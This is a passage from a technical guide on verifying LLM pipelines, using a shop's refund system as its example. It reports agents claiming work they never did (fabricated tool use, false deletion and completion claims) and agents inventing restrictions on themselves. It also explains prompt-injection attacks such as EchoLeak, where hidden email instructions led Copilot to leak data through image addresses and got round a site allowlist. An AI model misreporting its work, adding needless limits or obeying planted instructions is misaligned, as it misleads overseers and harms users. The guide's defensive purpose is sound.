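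Limits on amounts should apply to totals as well as single payments. The shop might cap the pipeline's payouts at £2,000 a day to limit the loss from a fault that affects every case. Retries should also be limited, because repeating the same bad call seldom helps. Unexpected argument values led to 19 of the 33 retry loops that Chen and colleagues found. After two failures, the pipeline could pass the case to staff.

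A retry is especially risky when the result of the first attempt is unknown. In one Codex bug, the harness stopped a command that ran too long, but a process the command had started kept running. A refund can likewise go through after the pipeline has stopped waiting for a response. Each refund should carry a unique reference that stays the same on every attempt, so the payment service can detect the repeat and pay only once.

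Reversible actions make it possible to correct mistakes that earlier checks missed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that shows an agent what each command changed and keeps the changes separate until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed less input from users.

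The shop could hold each refund and the email to the customer for an hour before sending them. This works only if something might reveal the mistake during that hour, such as a second comparison with the order. Holding changes also can't recover information that has already left the system. YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo the reading.

### When human approval becomes a formality

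Human approval could catch the £90 refund for the wrong item, but only if the member of staff sees the right evidence and pays attention to it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how the approval screen affects this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about actions proposed by an agent. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set. For example, a request to send a file to an approved auditor looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the file contains raw invoices and that the user allowed only totals.

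| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

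Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Rearranging it may not have helped further, because the plausible range for the difference between the last two screens includes zero. For the shop, a screen showing only "Approve £90 refund?" is the weakest version. A better screen would show the customer's message, both blue items and their prices, the photograph and the exact payment.

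A better screen can also make staff refuse more good requests. If 200 refunds go to staff and 10 are wrong, then at the rates in the table, moving from the first screen to the last would stop about 3 more wrong payments (10 × 0.308) but lead staff to refuse about 11 more correct refunds (190 × 0.059). The change would be worthwhile if a wrong payment cost the shop more than about 3.6 times as much as a wrong refusal. These rates may be optimistic for ordinary work, since people probably look harder when half of what they see is unsafe.

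Users who are asked to approve every action can still let unnecessary ones through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 11 actions that its tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

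Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unnecessary actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. The reason is unclear from this experiment. People who chose "never" didn't see the request, which may have left more permissive people to answer it, and some participants joined the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended. Still, the result suggests that showing people fewer requests won't by itself make them more careful.

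Attention can also decline with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. They also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality directly.

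Users approve single actions much more often than plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Hyrax, a blog that reported Anthropic's figures in more detail, adds that users reject 39% of the tool's plans. People may read a plan more closely than a single command, though they also have more reasons to reject a plan.

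Hyrax also describes a test in which people saw 1,053 dangerous commands and caught 143 of them (13.6%). They caught roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to classify each command blocked 937 (89%). The test came from the company that makes the automated check, so its results need independent confirmation.

He and Yu report an even larger benefit from using several model reviewers with different roles. Their panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single reviewer, and added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. The panel was their own prototype, and the safety figures exclude ambiguous cases, which are likely the hardest to judge.

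Approval has become a formality when staff approve wrong requests about as often as right ones. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this. The late-session result comes close to that point, since people blocked about 5% of dangerous commands, while users in ordinary work reject about 3% of all requests. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups.

A shop whose staff approve refunds proposed by a language model can measure how many errors they catch by adding known errors to the approval queue, with real payments disabled for those cases. If staff approve 11 of 20 refunds for the wrong item, approval stops fewer than half of these errors. The shop should tell staff that it runs these tests and vary their timing, so that the results cover the end of a shift as well as the start.

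Each approval should apply to one item, one amount and one card, and the shop should accept it only once. Otherwise, the pipeline could get approval for one refund and use it to pay another. If any detail changes after approval, the code should require a new approval.

### What stricter limits cost

People are also tempted to remove limits that block useful work. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so an agent could clear duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Sandboxes, which restrict the files and services a program can reach, have blocked ordinary tests and software builds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

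Agents can also invent restrictions. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems as personal assistants in 60-day simulations. Of 1,936 classified failures, 18.9% came mainly from a restriction the agent had imposed on itself. One agent, for example, treated a rejected request as an order to wait for another record, saved that as a note and was still waiting days later. The share ranged from 2.4% for Astra, which ran in a different harness, to 29.8% for Qwen. When the researchers corrected a note that wrongly banned contact with someone, agents resumed the enquiries the rules allowed.

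A vague warning in the refund prompt, such as "be very careful with refunds", could make the model refuse valid claims or pass nearly everything to staff. A precise limit in code makes such warnings less necessary.

To measure a limit's effects, the shop can replay past requests with and without the limit, using a payment tool that moves no money. It should count the correct refunds that still go through, the correct refunds that the limit delays or blocks, and the wrong payments that it stops. The sample should include enough unusual but valid cases, such as an order with two broken items, because a strict limit is most likely to fail on those.

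Suppose the shop considers lowering its approval limit from £50 to £30 to catch the £40 refund for the wrong item. In the replay, this would send another 150 refunds in every 1,000 to staff, costing £1,050 at £7 each. If 3% of those 150 are for the wrong item and each mistake loses £60, perfect reviewers would save only £270 (150 × 0.03 × £60). The shop would do better to keep the £50 limit and send smaller refunds to staff only when the item is in doubt.

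## Checking what the output says and where it goes

A pipeline can take the right action and still produce a harmful output. A reviewer should ask four questions about each output, because a good answer to one reveals little about the others:

- Does it parse? Code has to be able to read the reply and find the fields it needs.
- Are its values right? Each value should match the message or record it came from.
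- Is its account of events true? A statement about what the pipeline did should match the logs.
- Is it safe for whoever or whatever receives it? Text that is harmless on a screen may act as a command in another program.

Suppose the shop refunds £40 and the model writes a well-formed reply confirming £40, but adds a link to an unknown website it found in a product description. The reply passes the first three questions but is still unsafe to send.

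### What a schema guarantees

A schema lists the fields an output must have and the type of value each may hold. Developers can ask for a schema in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding. At each step, constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema, and the model chooses from the rest. If a field must hold a whole number, this stops the model from writing "ninety pounds" there, but not from writing 9000 when the correct value is 4000.

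Suppose a customer has confirmed that the £90 item arrived broken, and the model returns this record:

```json
{
  "order": "10482",
  "item": "blue-large",
  "reason": "damaged",
  "amount_pence": 4000
}
```

The schema requires an order number, one of the two item codes, a reason from a fixed list and a whole number of pence. The record satisfies all of this, but its amount, 4000 pence (£40), is the price of the other item. A stricter schema wouldn't help much, since 4000 is correct for some refunds, so code should fill in the amount.

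A schema can also force the model to guess, for example by leaving space for only one item number. The schema should allow "not stated" for any detail the customer may leave out, and the code that reads the record should handle that value.

### How often valid output contains wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting answers into a given schema. On 5,000 text passages, the best model got 83.0% of values exactly right. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97% of its replies but got every field right in only 48.6%. In one case, people at a meeting gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35".

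The scoring is strict. A model gets no credit if it writes "United States" where the answer key has "American", or if it lists the right values in the wrong order. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4's score rises from 82.5% to 88.7%. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could. They work for the company behind one of the tested models. The exact percentages may not apply to short refund messages, but the gap between valid and correct output is too large for strict marking alone to explain.

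They also compared asking for the schema in the prompt with having the provider enforce it, using three models on 115 meeting transcripts. The transcripts were much harder than the text passages. A reply that broke the schema scored zero for its values, so any gain in accuracy could come partly from fewer invalid replies. The last column below divides accuracy by the share of valid replies, which removes most of that effect.

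| Model | Valid replies, before and after enforcement | Values correct, before and after | Values correct in valid replies, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 95.6% | 23.7%, 27.0% | 27.6%, 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3%, 86.9% | 19.0%, 21.2% | 24.6%, 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9%, 80.8% | 18.0%, 17.3% | 20.7%, 21.4% |

Enforcing the schema barely changed the accuracy of valid replies. It also didn't make every reply valid, so a program should still check each reply against the schema.

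*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) found a less favourable result with older and mostly smaller models. The models turned 995 synthetic emails, such as sick-leave requests, into records. All the prompts compared here included the schema and an example. Enforcing the schema as well reduced the number of unusable replies from 1,597 to 18 and the number of missing fields or values from 2,879 to 1,169, but it increased the number of wrong values and extra fields from 14,171 to 20,652.

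Part of that rise comes from how errors are counted, because an unusable reply has no fields to mark wrong. Enforcement also seems to have done some real harm. The number of perfect records fell slightly overall, from 7,791 to 7,646, and for one version of DeepSeek-R1 it fell from 433 to 364.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026), by contrast, found that constrained decoding consistently gave better results than unconstrained decoding when the prompt and output format were the same. It argues that if the prompt asks for the format the decoder enforces, the constraint removes only invalid replies. It also found that models can do worse when they have to reason inside JSON instead of in free text. That might explain the DeepSeek-R1 result, since the model normally reasons before it answers. But it wouldn't explain why GPT-4o also produced more imperfect records under enforcement in Tenckhoff and colleagues'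 test (555, up from 473).

On this evidence, the shop should enforce the schema but not expect enforcement to correct the values. It should let the model reason in free text before filling in the record, and compare accuracy with and without enforcement on its own messages.

### What repair and retry can hide

When a reply doesn't parse, many harnesses repair it or ask the model again. Aalto University's *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks*, a chapter of a programming course, warns that a retry policy can itself introduce silent failures or misleading defaults. In the refund pipeline, this could happen in several ways:

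- The reply reaches its length limit after "amount_pence": 90, with two zeros still to come. The harness adds the missing bracket, and the customer gets 90p.
- The model leaves out the reason, and the harness fills in its default, "changed mind".
- The model replies that two items match. The harness rejects this because there is no item code, and on the second attempt the model picks one.

The third case is the most troubling because the retry replaced a correct reply with a guess. If the log keeps only the final record, nobody can find out that this happened.

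Some repairs to a model's output are safe. In LangChain, a model kept putting the label "SQLQuery:" before its database queries, and developers made the harness remove it. Chen and colleagues describe a more debatable LangChain fix, to a parser that expected YES or NO and failed when the model gave a longer answer. Developers loosened it to accept replies such as "Not relevant (NO)", but a loose parser needs tests with answers that contain both words. A reasonable rule is that a repair may remove text around a value but may never supply or complete one.

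The software also needs a rule for empty replies. When Gemini CLI received one, it used to silently drop the user's latest message and carry on. It now retries and shows an error if every attempt fails.

Retries also make a pipeline look more reliable than it is. If 40 of 1,000 records fail to parse at first and 38 of those pass on the second attempt, the shop can report that 99.8% of records parse. Those 38 probably include many of the shop's most confusing messages, so staff should keep every attempt and read a sample of the retried cases separately.

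### Reports of work that never happened

In Codex issue 6562, the agent said it had tested a web application by starting it, opening the browser's developer tools, clearing the network log and inspecting a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. In a similar CrewAI case, an agent returned what looked like web search results without running its search tool.

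Such reports are easy to miss because of how an agent finishes. OpenAI explains that Codex keeps running tools until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. That message ends the turn, whether or not the work is done. In another Codex issue, the agent wrote that it was continuing and would return once the task was complete, but that message ended its turn, so no more work followed. Developers merged a change to the harness for only one of the 20 bugs involving fabricated claims in Chen and colleagues' study.

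Completely invented work is probably not the usual problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.2%). To see what kinds of claim go wrong, they also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. The refund examples below are invented.

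| What was wrong | Share of claims | Coding example | In the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report overstated what the work achieved | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place | The reply confirms a full refund when the shop has paid for one of two broken items |
| The report misstated an action, number or test result | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 | The reply gives £90 when the shop paid £40 |
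| The report gave an unproven cause or an incorrect technical rule | 12.4% | An agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it | The reply blames the customer's bank for a timeout |
| The report credited work or evidence to the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent reported a healthy new release, but the health check was for the old one | The reply gives the reference number of an earlier refund |

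The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had several faults. In many of these cases, the agent had done real work and the tests it mentioned had passed, so a reviewer who looks only for missing tool calls would not catch the faults.

The 37.2% includes claims that went beyond the evidence but may have been true. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is weaker than two independent readings. Still, two papers using other kinds of evidence also found agents misreporting their work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of a simulated set of personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints, 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. These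 percentages are shares of failures and complaints, not of all tasks.

Newer models still sometimes claim to have finished work they haven't done. In one test from *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of mailbox queries, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores its models on false completion claims and acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them. A harness should therefore check a sub-agent's report rather than accept it as a record of what happened.

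### The reply after a failed payment

Suppose the shop approves a £40 refund, but the payment company's system fails. The model still writes, "We have refunded £40 to your card."

The payment tool's result matters a great deal. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave models a question that only a tool could answer, made them call the tool and returned an unusable result. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the result couldn't support, or if it declined to answer and made up the reason.

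With an ordinary working prompt, 14.1% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash were dishonest. The rate varied with what the tool returned. It was 0% for an error status, 8.1% for empty results, 23.3% for corrupted values and 45.3% for an "ok" status with the value blanked out. So if the harness catches the payment failure and passes on "ok" with no data, it makes a false reply more likely. It should turn any result without a valid payment reference into an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues propose this kind of fix but didn't test it.

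They tested a short addition to the prompt that required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. An instruction to verify the result, with no failure status to choose, reduced them only to 6.5%. Giving the model a permitted way to report failure seems to help.

Even with the line, 6.1% of responses under CrewAI's standard prompt were dishonest, and some responses had a correct FAILED line followed by a false explanation. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so it didn't measure how often a model would write FAILED after a successful call. The main tests also used one older model and simulated tools.

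For payments, the shop can have code read the payment record and insert the matching sentence, so the model writes only the rest of the email.

| Payment record for this refund | Sentence that code inserts |
|---|---|
| Paid | "We have refunded £40 to your original card." |
| Accepted but not yet paid | "We have submitted a £40 refund to your original card." |
| Rejected | "We couldn't complete your refund, so we have passed your case to our staff." |
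| No answer | "We are checking the status of your refund." |

Code should match the record by reference number, item and amount, or it may pick up an earlier refund. It should also open the staff case before sending the third sentence, or the shop itself will have made a false report.

The model could still add "your money is on its way" below a sentence about a rejected payment. Telling it not to discuss the payment will make this less likely but not prevent it. For rejected and unanswered payments, where a false promise does the most harm, the shop could send a fixed email with no text from the model. The email would sound stiffer, but that seems acceptable.

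The reviewer should judge the payment and the reply separately, as *HINTBench* (2026) recommends for actions and reports in general. If the payment fails and the reply says so, the output stage has worked. The benchmark also counts a report as false if it overstates a partial result, such as when an agent uploads three of five files and reports uploading all five.

### When another program runs the model's text

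Some programs treat part of the text they receive as instructions. A shell, which runs typed commands, does this, and databases, browsers and spreadsheets can too.

In Gemini CLI issue 3037, the model wrote a commit message, the note attached to a set of code changes. It put backticks around some of the words, a common way to mark code. The harness passed the message to the git program through a shell. As Eren (2023) explains in *A reminder to use single quotes when writing commit messages*, a shell runs anything between backticks as a command, even inside double quotes, and puts the command's output in its place. The marked words disappeared from the message.

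The damage here was small, but the shell could have run a harmful command if the backticks had contained different words. The model made no mistake, since backticks are acceptable in a commit message. The harness should have run git directly and passed the message as a separate argument, so that no shell would interpret it.

A rule in the prompt is a poor substitute for checking the output. Flutter's *gemini invoke*, a set of instructions for a Gemini agent, tells the model never to use command substitution and lists three ways of writing it, but omits a fourth, backticks.

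Attackers have used similar weaknesses. Cyera's *From Prompt to Exploit* describes two flaws in Gemini CLI that let an attacker run any command with the program's permissions. In 2025, SC Media reported a third, in which text hidden in a licence file led Gemini CLI to send private settings to an outside server without showing this in its output. Google has fixed all three.

The security organisation OWASP calls this kind of weakness "improper output handling" and numbers it LLM05 in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language model applications. Its basic advice is to treat a model's output like input from an untrusted user. The list has a separate entry for misinformation, which fits the distinction between unsafe text and false text.

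The right protection depends on where the text is going.

| Destination | What could go wrong | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Backticks, semicolons and other characters start a command | Run the program directly, with each argument separate |
| Database | An apostrophe ends the value early, and the rest becomes part of the command | Use a parameterised query |
| Web page | Angle brackets create a tag, which may run a script | Convert special characters to their HTML codes |
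| Spreadsheet | A cell that begins with "=" becomes a formula | Store the cell as text |

Escaping converts special characters so that a program displays them instead of acting on them. Code should escape text once, just before it reaches its destination, and the stored copy should keep the original characters. If the harness escapes a case note for a web page before storing it, a customer who wrote "lamp & shade" may later get an email about a "lamp &amp;amp; shade".

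Escaping can't help when the model's output is meant to run as a command, such as a database query for a sales report. The shop then has to limit what the command can do, for example by running it from an account that can read only the sales table.

### Data that leaves through links and images

A reply can leak data even if it contains no commands. To display an image in the reply, a browser or email program automatically requests the image's web address, which can carry information after the site's name. If the address contains a customer's name, the owner of the image's server receives that name.

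EchoLeak, an attack that the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, used image addresses to leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. An attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with private data and put some of the data in the address of an image. The browser then sent the data to the attacker by loading the image, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that it had affected no customers.

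Copilot's web page restricted which sites could supply images, but the attack got round this by using a permitted Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses. Attackers can therefore bypass a list of trusted sites if any service on it will fetch addresses outside the list.

In the refund pipeline, a supplier could hide an instruction in a product description for the model to add an image whose address contains the customer's details. The shop doesn't need images from the model, so code should remove them all. Code should also remove any links the model writes, including plain web addresses, because many email programs make those clickable. When a reply needs a link, the model can choose a label such as "returns page", and code can insert the address.

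### Summaries that change the meaning

Rewording can make a statement false without changing any of the numbers in it. Three kinds of change are easy to overlook:

| What changes | Source | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "Refunds usually arrive within five days" | "Your refund will arrive within five days" |
| Conditions | "You may keep the item if you send a photograph of the damage" | "You may keep the item" |
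| Attribution | "The customer reports that the item arrived broken" | "The item arrived broken" |

The third change could matter if the customer and the courier later disagree, because the case note would seem to contain the shop's own finding.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the source, such as a result about the people in one trial turned into a statement about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

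Those models are now old, and a refund email is much simpler than a scientific paper, but Yang and colleagues found the same kind of change in recent coding sessions. In the audio case, a delegated assessment suggested that a component might not be receiving sound, but the final report stated that it carried no audio data at all. The researchers classified 25 of the 339 claims (7.4%) as unsupported causal explanations.

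A reviewer can search the original for words that express conditions or how certain a claim is, such as "may", "usually", "if" and "unless", and check whether each one is still in the summary. This is quick, but it misses rewordings and flags harmless changes. For important conditions, the shop should use its own approved sentence.

### Claim-by-claim checks and failure tests

The most thorough check splits a reply into claims and looks for the source of each. Suppose the model writes: "We're sorry your blue item arrived broken. We have refunded £40, which will reach you in three days. You can keep the item."

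| Claim | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's blue item arrived broken | Customer's message | Acceptable in an apology, but the case note should attribute it to the customer |
| The shop has refunded £40 | Payment record | Supported |
| The money will arrive in three days | None | Remove |
| The customer can keep the item | Policy, if the customer sends a photograph | Restore the condition |

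Yang and colleagues automated this for coding reports with a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare them with the record of the agent's work. The detector found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The difference shows that it helps to tell the model what kinds of mismatch to look for.

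A larger share of the detector's alarms would be wrong in a pipeline that makes fewer errors. The detector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the faithful claims. If 1,000 refund emails contained 4,000 claims and only 40 were false, the detector would catch about 35 of them and flag about 89 true ones, so roughly 70% of its alarms would be wrong. The shop could still use the detector to choose which emails staff read before sending, but shouldn't block every email it flags.

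A claim-by-claim check also misses omissions. In a Spotify task from *AgentDecept*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested items but abandoned the removals. It marked the task complete and reported only the additions. Every claim about the additions could be true. To find omissions, the reviewer has to list everything the customer asked for and check that the reply accounts for each request.

The reviewer should also trigger failures on purpose, since they may be rare in ordinary traffic. Aalto University's course does this by replacing the live model with a prepared series of responses, so each failure happens on demand. For the refund pipeline, the series could include these cases.

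| Prepared response | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| The payment tool returns "ok" with no reference number | Treat the payment as unconfirmed |
| The model returns an empty reply, or only spaces | Retry a limited number of times, then pass the case to staff |
| The reply stops halfway through an amount | Reject it without completing the number |
| The "reason" field contains "I can't help with this request" | Pass the case to staff, and don't store the sentence as the customer's reason |
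| The case note contains an apostrophe, backticks and a line that begins with "=" | Show the same characters in the database, web page and spreadsheet |
| The email contains an image from an outside site | Remove the image before sending |

A model's refusal is easy to miss because it is ordinary text and fits any field that accepts a sentence. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" catches some refusals but can also block a legitimate email, like one telling a customer that the shop can't help with a claim made after 30 days. The shop can reduce this confusion by giving the model a separate status field for requests it declines and by including a few correctly refused refunds in the tests.

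## Checking that meaning survives from one stage to the next

A stage can pass its own tests and still cause errors in the next one, because the later stage receives only what the earlier stage recorded.

Suppose the shop also accepts returns from customers who change their minds, under the policy "refund unless the item was opened". A customer wants to return £40 headphones and writes, "I've opened the box but haven't used them." To keep prompts short, the pipeline now passes a one-line note between stages instead of a full record.

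| Stage | What it reads | What it writes | Its own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Message and policy | "Item: unopened policy applies" | Does the note name the right policy? Yes |
| Decision | The note | A £40 refund | Does the action suit an unopened item? Yes |
| Output | The note and the payment result | "As your item is unopened, we have refunded £40" | Does the reply match the note and the payment? Yes |

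The first stage used "unopened" as the name of a policy, but the second treated it as a fact about the headphones. The shop has refunded an opened item, even though all three tests passed.

A better model at the decision stage wouldn't fix this. The interpretation stage could write the same note for a customer who hadn't opened the box. The two customers should get different answers, so a decision based only on that note must be wrong for one of them.

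The reviewer can test for this by running the first stage on two messages that differ only in whether the customer opened the box. If the notes are the same, the hand-over has lost the deciding fact. A safer hand-over keeps the rule and the fact apart:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Refund unless the item was opened | Policy |
| Opened | Yes | "I've opened the box" |
| Decision | Refuse | Code, from the two fields above |

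If the customer hadn't mentioned the box, the second field would be "not stated" and the pipeline should ask.

Teams often miss meaning lost between stages because they test each stage on tidy inputs written by hand. The decision stage is then never tested on the notes that the interpretation stage produces. Some tests should therefore run all the stages together and compare the final action with the original message.

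A later stage may not ask about an odd note either. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists "semantic drift in sequential handoffs" among the risks of systems built from several agents. In the paper's experiments, agents with fixed roles tended to continue their own tasks when something was ambiguous rather than ask for clarification.

### When the harness condenses the context

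A single agent can lose information in the same way. When its conversation gets too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The next call to the model then depends on what the summary kept.

In Codex issue 5957, an agent had edited several files in a Java project when the harness compacted its context. Chen and colleagues report that the summary left out those edits. The agent then made a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user instead of continuing the task. No warning appeared, so the user had to compare the conversation with the files to find out what had happened.

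Leaving the context uncompacted is also risky. In a CrewAI case from the same study, a user asked for one database record and the agent fetched ten thousand. The next request was too long for the model and the agent crashed, which at least made the failure visible.

The harness can look up some facts instead of relying on the summary for them. After compaction, code could list the changed files from the project's version history and add the list to the prompt. In the refund pipeline, code should likewise look up past payments and add them to the prompt. If a summary omits a £40 refund that the shop has already paid, the model may propose it again.

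A summary can also keep nearly all the words and still change an exception. *When Less is More* (2026) gives an example in which "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" becomes "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny". The paper trained models to compress text so that another model could reconstruct it. When text was compressed to a sixteenth of its length, the largest Llama model scored higher than a much smaller one on word overlap with the original (0.86 against 0.81). But its reconstructions gave correct answers to 60% of questions about details such as who did what and which exceptions applied, compared with 83% for the smaller model. These models compressed text into numerical codes, so the figures may not apply to written summaries, but they show that word overlap is a poor test of whether meaning has survived.

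### What a pipeline loses at its hand-overs

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy a pipeline loses when its later stages can't see the original request. They ran each pipeline in two versions. In one, every stage saw the original problem. In the other, the first stage saw the problem and each later stage saw only the previous stage's output. The model, the stages, their instructions and the limit on reply length stayed the same. The "decomposition tax" is the difference:

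tax = accuracy when every stage sees the original − accuracy when each later stage sees only the last message

They tested 21 open models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM-Hard and MATH-500, using 200 problems for each combination of model, pipeline and problem set. The largest loss in the main comparisons came from gemma-3-12B in a four-stage pipeline on MATH-500. It solved 15.0% of the problems when later stages received only the last message and 55.5% when they also received the original problem, a difference of 40.5 percentage points. Of the 20 models that ran this pipeline on both problem sets, 17 had a loss clearly above zero on MATH-500 and 16 did on GSM-Hard.

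Including the original problem makes the prompt longer, and the extra length might help by itself. To test this, the researchers ran a placebo on GSM-Hard with three models, replacing all but at most one of the problem's words with blanks and keeping its layout. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point. The missing content therefore seems to matter, at least on GSM-Hard. The researchers didn't run a placebo on MATH-500, where the tax was largest.

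Showing half the problem recovered almost none of the loss, and showing three-quarters recovered only 15% to 40%. A shop that repeats an excerpt of the customer's message could likewise leave out the part that matters.

### Keeping the relationships between facts

The wording of one instruction can make a large difference. In a separate three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues changed what one stage had to pass on and whether it wrote a list or prose. The table gives the tax for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

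| What the stage had to pass on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, the question and every stated relationship | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and the question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

A list can state every number in a problem correctly but lose the relationship between them. Suppose Ann has 12 apples, three times as many as Ben, and the question is how many Ben has. If one stage writes "12 apples; 3 times; find Ben's apples", the next stage can't tell whether to divide and get 4 or multiply and get 36.

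Asking for "every relationship stated between them" reduced the loss caused by using a list from 36.5 points to 7.0. The same change reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. In the refund pipeline, "unless" states the relationship between the opened box and the refund, so the instruction should explicitly ask for that relationship.

### Where to show the original again

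If only one stage can see the original again, it should be one after the hand-over that loses information. Later stages depend on earlier ones, but however good an earlier stage's output is, the detail would still be lost at that hand-over.

Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline where the second hand-over was the one that lost information. Showing gemma-3-12B the original just before that hand-over lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.5 points. Showing it the original just afterwards raised accuracy by 23.5 points, nearly as much as the 25.0 points gained by showing it at every stage. For all seven models, showing the original after the hand-over worked better than showing it before on both problem sets, and on MATH-500 showing it before was worse than not showing it again at all.

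In the refund pipeline, the first call already reads the message and policy, but the second call also needs them as input.

The lossy hand-over may be harder to identify in other pipelines. The researchers wrote down a rule for predicting from the prompts which stages would benefit from seeing the original, but it failed when they then tested it on two new pipelines. In one of them, showing the original to a stage the rule had excluded added 14 points for two models. A team should therefore try showing the original to one stage at a time and measure the result.

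### What the study leaves open

The models had between 1 billion and 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The three newest still lost 10.0 to 37.0 points on MATH-500. The researchers could cleanly measure only one task outside mathematics. The loss there was smaller in all four comparisons, but those covered only two models. The paper is still under review.

Bu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Radhakrishnan and colleagues that found a much smaller loss. Average accuracy over four question-answering tasks fell from 85.6% when a question's parts were answered in one context to 81.8% when each part was answered in a separate one. That comparison changed the number of calls as well as what each call could see, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the smaller loss is a reason not to expect a 40-point loss in a refund pipeline.

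Showing the original again recovers only part of the accuracy lost by splitting a task. A single call to gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 55.5% for the repaired pipeline. Across all tests of the four-stage pipeline, the repaired version beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons.

A team should therefore ask whether it needs separate calls. The shop could combine interpretation and decision in one call, but before it pays, it should still require a record that code can check. Separate calls would let the shop keep untrusted attachments away from the call that proposes payments.

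### How documents change over repeated edits

Pipelines also lose meaning when a model edits the same document many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures this across 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and Python code.

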